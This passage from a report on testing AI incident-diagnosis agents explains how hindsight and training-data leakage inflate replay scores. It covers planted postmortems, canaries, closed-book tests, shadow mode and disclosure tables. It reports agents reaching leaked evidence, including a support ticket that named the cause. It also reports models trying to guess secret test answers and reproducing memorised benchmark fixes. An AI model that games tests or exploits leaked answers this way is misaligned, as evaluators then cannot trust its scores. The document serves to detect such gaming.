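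Luo and Peng (2026) tested this method on questions about Wikipedia articles in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*. Each model answered the same 135 questions under three conditions. In the first, it had only the permitted sources. In the second, a source also stated the correct answer. In the third, that source instead stated a wrong answer of the same type and similar length. The models accessed the sources in four ways, including through a search tool and a memory store.

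| Model | Permitted sources only | Correct answer planted | Wrong answer planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

The models scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher when the planted answer was correct than when it was wrong. The source looked the same in both conditions, so the difference was due to the models following the planted value, not to having an extra page to read.

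Luo and Peng also split the answer between two sources, so that neither was sufficient alone. The two models they tested still scored 11.8 and 14.6 points higher with the correct value. But a detector that looked for one source matching both the question and the answer no longer worked, and tended to rank leaked successes below those without leakage. The same could happen with the checkout incident if one ticket contained "caused by change 4711" and another record described that change.

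These were small models answering short questions, so using the method on incidents is still a proposal. For the checkout replay, the tester could make one copy with no postmortem, one with the real postmortem, and one with a false postmortem that blames an expired security certificate. An agent that blames the certificate in the third copy has relied on the false postmortem more than the telemetry.

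An agent that rejects the false postmortem may still depend on the real one. It may check the certificate, find it valid and go back to the telemetry, but a true postmortem could still save it time and help it avoid mistakes. The test can also be unfair to an agent that reasonably trusts its company's documents. The tester should therefore use these runs only to look for dependence, and leave them out of the agent's score.

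A canary is a simpler kind of planted record. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose hiding random strings in places where an honest agent has no reason to look. If a string from the hidden postmortem appears in the agent's output, the agent has reached that file. This method causes few false alarms, but it misses agents that read the file without repeating the string. It also can't show whether the file affected the diagnosis.

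### Asking for the answer without the evidence

None of these methods reliably detects an answer that the model remembers from training. To check for one, the tester can run a closed-book test, which asks the model for the answer without giving it the evidence.

Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the 66 bug reports that don't contain the exact name of a faulty file or function. The model had no access to the repository, tools or the internet.

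| What GPT-5.4 received | Correct files named | Correct functions named |
|---|---|---|
| Report with its issue number | 43.9% | 17.1% |
| Report without its issue number | 42.7% | 21.1% |
| Project name and issue number only | 0% | 0% |
| Report and repository | 76.0% | 46.7% |

Issue numbers did not help GPT-5.4, which suggests that it had not memorised the fixes together with their numbers. It still identified about a fifth of the correct functions without seeing any code. Some of that may be memory, but the reports also contain the names of related parts of the software, from which a model familiar with the project can make an informed guess.

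The 46.7% with the repository may not come entirely from reasoning either. A model might fail to recall a fix from the report alone but recognise the faulty lines when it sees them. Jiang and colleagues accept that their test can't rule this out.

More persistent questioning can reveal more leakage. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 received the reference fix for each task and had 15 turns to get another model to reproduce details of it. Given only a task's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the problem description and the exact fix, including line numbers. GPT-5 could have given away the fix in a hint, so a separate model checked the strongest cases for this, and people reviewed the published ones.

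In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each SWE-bench Verified problem a piece at a time and had experts judge whether a model's replies contained details it hadn't yet received. Every model showed signs of memory on more than 65% of tasks. That count includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which it might have guessed. On more than 18% of tasks, the models recalled details of the fix or its tests, which is much stronger evidence of memory.

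They then disguised the repositories by rewording the problems, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. Success rates on the older tasks fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. On tasks newer than the models, the same disguise didn't lower success rates, although the agents needed more steps. This suggests that the drop was due to lost familiarity and not just to harder code.

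A team could run both tests on the checkout incident by asking the agent, without telemetry, what caused the slowdown that day, and by renaming the services and shifting the dates. It should ask the same question about some invented incidents to allow for lucky guesses, because "someone changed a setting" is a good guess for almost any outage. It should also repeat the question with the agent's prompts and memory in place. If the agent can answer only then, the answer came from its prompts or memory rather than the model's training.

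### Testing on new incidents

An incident that happened after the model's training ended can't be in its training data. If the team also froze the agent's prompts, tools and memory before the incident, nobody can have tuned the agent on it. A large drop in score from old incidents to new ones is therefore a sign of contamination or tuning.

A lower success rate on new incidents doesn't prove leakage, because the new incidents may be harder. The comparison also needs many cases. With 50 old and 50 new incidents and a success rate of about 60%, the difference has a standard error of almost 10 points, so only a drop of about 20 points or more would be hard to explain by chance.

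Jiang and colleagues looked for a similar pattern without collecting new bugs. Models that had memorised older bugs should have scored higher on them, but GPT-5.4's scores had almost no correlation with a bug's age (−0.027). Across 13 models, the correlations ranged from −0.112 to 0.062. These results are mildly reassuring, but if every bug predated a model's training cutoff, the model could have seen them all and the correlation could still be zero.

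Using new incidents doesn't prevent leakage during the test, because the ticket, fix and postmortem may already exist. The team has to check a week-old incident's inputs as carefully as an older one's.

A set of new incidents also goes out of date, because later models may train on any reports that become public. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding a changing set of recent ones.

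### Running in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent works before any later records exist, and nobody can choose its evidence or adjust its prompt based on the outcome. The tester stores the agent's diagnosis with a timestamp and grades it once the cause is known.

The tested agent may still read chat messages that the deployed agent couldn't, and the team may still count only the incidents whose cause it later confirmed.

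Live tests are also hard to repeat. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that testing on deployed systems gives up controlled conditions and may put those systems at risk. Shadow mode avoids most of the risk because the agent can't change anything. A team can also compare several agents fairly by having them watch the same incident, but it can't use shadow mode to test next month's version on today's outage.

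A team could check its replays by running the agent in shadow mode for a few months, saving its live diagnoses, and then replaying the same incidents with the same frozen agent. A higher score in replay would suggest leakage, while a lower score would suggest that the replay is missing evidence. Equal scores would be less informative, because the effects of leakage and missing evidence can cancel out.

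### What transcripts cannot reveal

Mohl and colleagues point out that a reviewer can't find a flaw that leaves no trace in the transcript. Using hindsight to choose which evidence to save is such a flaw. Suppose one builder saves a snapshot of data from checkout and its database because a rule written before the incident says to, and another saves the same data after reading the postmortem. An agent would make the same queries and get the same replies with either snapshot, so the transcripts would be identical even though only the second builder used hindsight.

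Transcripts also don't reveal leakage through tuning. A transcript may include the prompt line telling the agent to compare the connection limit with last week's value, but it doesn't show whether an engineer wrote that line in April, after the search outage, or on day 7, after watching the agent fail on this incident. If the developers tried 20 prompts and kept the best, the transcript contains only that one.

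To find these faults, the tester needs the development history of the replay and the agent. This includes the rule for choosing evidence and the date it was written, dated versions of each prompt and tool, and a list of the incidents the developers used for tuning. The tester can also rerun the same incidents with broader snapshots, or with a version of the agent that predates them, and see whether the score falls.

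Shadow mode avoids all the leakage routes in the table below if the team freezes the agent beforehand. The tester has to combine several methods to detect leakage in a replay.

| Leakage route | Methods that can reveal it | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Later records in tickets, repositories or on the web | Input check, lookup keys, transcript review, planted records | Edited records with old dates, answers split between records |
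| The model's training | Closed-book questions, disguised systems, new incidents | Memories that only the real evidence triggers |
| Evidence chosen with hindsight | History of the snapshot, rerun with broader evidence | Choices that nobody recorded |
| A system configured after the incident | Build dates, comparison with old settings | Old versions that nobody kept |
| An agent changed after the incident | Version history, closed-book questions with its memory on, new incidents | Shortcuts that work on every case in the test |

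## What an evaluation report should disclose

An evaluation report must state what the agent could read, who wrote the reference answers, and whether anyone tuned the agent on the test incidents. A buyer can't learn these facts from a claim like "our agent diagnosed 66% of past incidents", which a team can publish whether it checked its replay thoroughly or not at all. Existing guidance covers only some of these disclosures.

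### Existing guidance

Public bodies have recently begun to advise testers on what to publish, and the four documents described here are all voluntary. NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments on a draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft and comes from nine countries and the European Union. *What information should AI evaluators share?* is a blog post from ISED, Canada's industry ministry. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) proposes templates that NIST plans to submit to a standards committee.

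| Guidance | Date and status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI 800-2 | Initial public draft, 30 January 2026; comments closed on 31 March | Automated benchmark tests of language models and agents |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Published July 2026; still cites the draft of AI 800-2 | Running existing automated tests of models, but not tests of agents |
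| Amironesei and Dunietz | Initial public draft, July 2026; comments closed on 16 September | Datasets and models, but not whole AI systems |
| ISED | Undated | AI evaluations in general |

Much of this advice applies directly to a replay. ISED wants testers to state at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest. The International Network adds that testers who revise a test as they go should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. With that record, a reader could see whether a team had rewritten the judge's instructions after looking at the agent's answers.

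But the official guidance offers least on agents, which are what replays test. The International Network leaves agents to other publications, and Amironesei and Dunietz leave out whole systems because the practice of documenting them is less mature. An incident agent is a whole system, and its prompts, tools and memory can all contain hindsight. ISED does want testers to say when they created a dataset. For the checkout replay that date would be day 8, but a reader couldn't work out from it when anyone could first have read the change-log entry.

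According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises testers to consider publishing a result for each test item as well as the average, and to qualify their claims. It also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers argue that one run per task isn't enough, and in their own work they ran each task five times. An agent with a 60% success rate might always solve the same 24 of 40 incidents, or it might solve every incident three times out of five. Engineers can plan around the failures in the first case because, unlike those in the second, they are predictable.

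### Guidance from operations research

Bilal and colleagues write for people who test operations agents, so their survey is closer to what a replay needs. They propose an "intentionally boring" report card covering the data and how the tester split it, the agent's tools and budgets, the checks on its actions, logs of its steps, tests under changed conditions, and cost and speed.

They also set a minimum standard for splitting past incidents into those the agent learns from and those it is tested on. The split should be time-aware, with every learning incident before every test incident, and duplicate-aware, with recurrences of the same fault kept on one side. The report should include the results of overlap checks.

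A strict duplicate-aware split would remove the March outage from the agent's memory, although a deployed agent would have it. A team can keep both incidents if it reports the overlap. Suppose 12 of 40 test incidents resemble an earlier one, and the agent succeeds in 75% of its runs on those 12 and 45% on the other 28. Its average success rate is 54%, but a company whose incidents rarely repeat should expect a rate closer to 45%.

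Bilal and colleagues recommend reporting each figure with the source of its correct answers, the period it covers, its uncertainty and the treatment of missing data. If a study lacks what it needs to calculate a figure, they recommend marking it as not estimable. Their report card has no specific entry for when each record became readable or when someone last changed the agent's prompt.

Zhao and colleagues recorded the data sources, tool access, permissions and test setting of each of the 22 systems in their survey. They also treated each test as evidence only for the component it tested. If a company has used its log collector in production for years but has tested the model's diagnoses only on saved incidents, it has only offline evidence for the diagnoses. A report should therefore name the component that each result describes.

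Zhao and colleagues also recommend that an agent's record of its investigation tie each observed fact to a source and a time interval, and that the agent work from a versioned map of services, settings and owners. An auditor could then use both to check whether the agent saw a connection limit of 20 or today's limit of 200.

Ghosh and colleagues, whose replays of Diviner depend on restoring old versions, show how to report several measures together. For each, they state which investigations they counted and how they defined success. They don't directly compare figures from different groups of incidents.

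Many published reports omit simpler facts than these. In *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims*, tairc cites an analysis of more than 101,000 reported results, 96.5% of which lacked at least one detail from a minimum list for reproducing them. Some of the most common gaps were technical settings, such as the maximum length of an answer, which matter less than dates for judging whether an agent had hindsight.

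Research on trading agents is a closer comparison, because testing a strategy on old prices carries an obvious risk of hindsight. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found time-consistent splits in only 50 of 80 studies and controls for survivorship bias in 48. A trading test has survivorship bias if it includes only companies that still exist, much as a replay may include only incidents that somebody managed to explain.

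### A disclosure table for replays

tairc suggests a simple way to decide what belongs in a report. Imagine deleting a field, and ask whether a reasonable reader could then reach a different conclusion. The date of the agent's prompt passes this test, because a prompt written after the incident could contain the answer. The colour scheme of the monitoring dashboard doesn't.

The table below combines the guidance with the leakage routes described in earlier sections. No standards body has adopted it. The entries come from an invented test in which the shop replays 40 incidents from June, including the checkout incident. The agent works on each incident in five ordinary runs and five strict runs.

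| Field | Entry for the checkout incident |
|---|---|
| Simulated use and decision time | The agent advises the engineer on call. It starts at 14:05 on day 1, and the evidence stays frozen at that time |
| Availability rule for each source | Telemetry and change log: when each entry became searchable. Ticket: when someone saved each edit. Documents: when someone published each version |
| Snapshot date and method | Exported on day 8. A rule written in April selected every service that checkout calls, directly or through one other service |
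| Excluded records | Change-log entry, rollback, later ticket edits and comments, fix commit, new alert rule, postmortem, revised runbook |
| System and agent versions | Settings, alert rules and service map from 14:05 on day 1. Agent's model, prompt and tools from 31 May. Judge's model and instructions from 31 May |
| Who wrote the labels, when and from what | The engineer on call wrote the reference answer on day 7 from the postmortem. On day 9, an engineer who hadn't read the postmortem decided what the 14:05 evidence could support |
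| Tuning incidents | 31 incidents from May, none from June |
| Network and memory access | Saved copies of the database manual, the supplier's status page and the shop's documents. No live web. Memory of incidents up to April |
| Detection methods and counts | Input check, search for six lookup keys, and AI review of all five strict runs. Three runs flagged, and people confirmed all three |
| Treatment of flagged attempts | The agent had opened a customer's support ticket that named the cause. The team removed the ticket and repeated all five strict runs, with no new flags |
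| Ordinary and strict scores | Ordinary: 5 of 5. Strict: 3 of 5. Too few runs to estimate inflation for this incident alone |
| Remaining unknown routes | The monitoring system may have corrected some metrics before day 8. The model's developer doesn't disclose its training data |

Some fields also need an entry for the whole test, such as how many incidents were excluded and why. The shop had 52 incidents in June and excluded 12 from the test, because nobody found the cause of 8 and the telemetry had expired for 4. Readers need those numbers as much as they need the list of records hidden from the agent.

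The detection entry should separate attempts from successes. When CAISI reviewed its security tests, it found that every model had tried to guess the secret answer to at least one challenge, but none of the guesses worked. Counting attempts as leaks would have made all the models' scores look unreliable. CAISI also described its figures as detections by one tool, not firm facts about any model. The checkout team should similarly write "we found no leak in the repeated runs" rather than "the replay has no leaks".

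### Reporting uncertainty

Incident tests are usually small, so the scores need intervals. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. The shop has only 40 incidents. These are its invented results, with intervals that allow for differences between incidents:

| Result over 40 incidents | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
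|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 66% | 54% to 78% |
| Strict runs | 54% | 41% to 67% |
| Difference | 12 points | 3 to 21 points |

The agent worked on the same incidents in both sets of runs, and the interval for the difference between the two scores excludes zero, even though the intervals for the scores themselves overlap. The report should include the third row, which gives the interval for the difference, because a reader can't calculate it from the first two rows and might take the overlap to mean that leakage made no difference.

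Repeating a run doesn't add a new incident. Bilal and colleagues recommend grouping repeated runs by incident when calculating uncertainty. If the shop treated its 200 strict runs as 200 separate incidents, the interval for the strict score would shrink to about 47% to 61%, making the result look almost twice as precise as it is.

### A weak statement and an adequate one

Suppose the shop's only disclosure is "we used historical data only". That would be true even if the agent could read the postmortem, the fix commit and the ticket comment naming the cause, since all three are historical data.

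"We removed every record dated after 14:05" is better but still inadequate, because that filter keeps the change-log entry, which is dated 13:50 but which nobody could read until 14:20. The statement also leaves out the alert rules, the agent's prompt and the choice of incidents.

An adequate statement might read:

> We tested the agent as an adviser to the engineer on call. We replayed 40 of our 52 incidents from June and excluded the other 12 because eight had no confirmed cause and four had lost their telemetry. In strict runs, we gave the agent only records that it could have read when it started work, although the monitoring system may have corrected some metrics before we saved them. We restored the settings and alert rules from the time of each incident, and we froze the agent on 31 May. It succeeded in 54% of strict runs (95% interval: 41% to 67%) and 66% of runs without the time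 limit on records. In strict runs, it succeeded 75% of the time on the 12 replayed incidents that resembled earlier ones and 45% of the time on the rest. We didn't test whether its advice shortens outages.

This is much longer than the weak version, but a reader can use it to check the shop's conclusion. If the agent had failed on all 12 missing incidents, its success rate for June would be about 42%. If it had solved them all, the rate would be about 65%. The actual rate is probably nearer 42%, since the engineers failed to solve 8 of the 12.

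### Confidential incidents

A company may have good reasons not to publish its incidents. Logs can contain customers' names, and a postmortem may describe a weakness that an attacker could still use. If the company publishes a replay, the answers could also end up in later models' training data. But these reasons don't justify leaving the disclosure table blank, because most of its entries describe how the company ran the test.

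ISED suggests giving the public, trusted bodies and the system's developers different amounts of detail. If testers can't release a dataset, ISED recommends that they explain how they created and checked it, and provide metadata and perhaps synthetic examples. Similarly, tairc argues that a report should disclose that restricted evidence exists, who may review it and which claims depend on it.

For a replay, the most useful metadata are timestamps without contents. The shop could publish a list of records, such as an alert that became readable 3 minutes before the agent started, a change record 15 minutes after it started and a postmortem 6 days later, and state whether the agent could read each one. Giving times relative to the agent's start hides the date of the outage. An outsider could use the list to check whether the shop had applied its own rule consistently, but not whether the timestamps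 were right or whether someone had edited the ticket.

The shop can also publish a hash of the snapshot, a short code calculated from its files. If anyone altered the files, the code would almost certainly change. An auditor who later received the snapshot could use the hash to confirm that it was the one the shop had committed to, but not that it was free of leaked information.

That requires an independent audit. The auditor would sign a confidentiality agreement, receive the snapshots, transcripts and version histories, and search for the answers with the agent's tools. The auditor doesn't need to inspect everything. If 8 of the 40 replays contained a leak, a random sample of 10 would have about a 92% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor would still have to recognise the leak, and could easily miss one that occurred in only a single replay.

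Readers also need to know about the auditor. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that audit reports cover the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the resources the auditor could access, the integrity of the process and any review of the work. Most of the reports reviewed for the study omitted important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. Access matters because an auditor who saw only transcripts could have found the support ticket but not a prompt written after the incident.

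Conflicts of interest are especially important to disclose for incident agents, because the companies that test them often sell them too. If nobody outside the company can see the evidence, a buyer has to rely on the company's reputation. The company could reduce this problem by publishing one or two complete replays with private details removed, then retiring those replays from the test.

### Missing evidence and cost

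Some fields will have no answer. If the shop replays an incident from last year, the telemetry may have expired and the ticket system may have kept no edit history. The shop should mark those fields "unknown" in the report rather than fill them in with today's settings.

The shop can sometimes keep incidents with incomplete histories if it reports a separate score for those with complete records. Suppose 10 of the 40 incidents have tickets with no edit history, and the agent succeeds in 66% of strict runs on those 10 and 50% on the other 30. The 10 may be easier, but the gap is a reason to look for edited descriptions that reveal the cause.

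Amironesei and Dunietz expect more extensive documentation to take more of an organisation's resources, though it can also save effort later. They recommend documenting continuously, which suits incidents particularly well because an engineer can find out in minutes on day 8 who wrote a label or changed a prompt, while a year later the people involved may have left. A script can record many of the dates and versions when it saves the snapshot, but people still have to explain the labels, the exclusions and the unknown routes.

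Making both kinds of runs on every incident is likely to cost more than the paperwork. With 40 incidents and five runs of each kind, the shop needs 400 runs. If each takes 15 minutes, Diviner's median time to a final conclusion, that is 100 hours of agent time, though many runs could happen at once. The shop could save money by making ordinary runs on only 10 incidents, chosen at random. The estimated difference between the two kinds of runs would then be uncertain by about 19 points either way, instead of about 9 with all 40 incidents, so the shop could miss moderate inflation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

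How much a report discloses should also depend on how the result will be used. ISED wants disclosure to be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk. An engineer comparing two versions of a read-only agent may need to report only the versions, the incidents used for tuning and any changes to the test. A company that advertises an agent able to roll back changes without approval should complete every field, and would still need to test the agent acting on a running system.

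### The risk of checklist compliance

A team can complete every field in a reporting template without learning whether its replay leaks. For example, a team that read only three transcripts can truthfully answer yes to "did you review transcripts?" ISED supports templates but warns that overly rigid ones may encourage gaming. Bilal and colleagues make a related point that cards documenting an agent's permissions and required checks can't enforce them.

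Asking for counts, dates and names makes it harder to give an empty answer. A team that has to write "We read 3 of 200 transcripts" instead of "yes" reveals how little it checked. An auditor can also pick a few entries without warning and ask for the evidence behind them, such as the April version of the rule for selecting services.

Readers can discourage disclosure if they treat every reported leak as a failure. Suppose one company reads 20 of its 200 transcripts and reports no leaks, while another reads all 200, finds three leaks and repeats the affected runs. The second company's replay probably has less leakage, but a buyer who only counts reported leaks would prefer the first. If buyers also mark companies down for every "unknown", companies will learn to write "none". A buyer should instead ask how much each unknown could change the score.

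Even an honest report goes out of date. tairc recommends reviewing a claim when the model, prompt, tools or other important parts of the system change. If the checkout team adds "compare the connection limit with last week's value" to the agent's prompt in July, the June report no longer describes the agent in use. The team needs incidents from after the change to update the score, and can't replay the June incidents because it wrote the new line after studying one of them.
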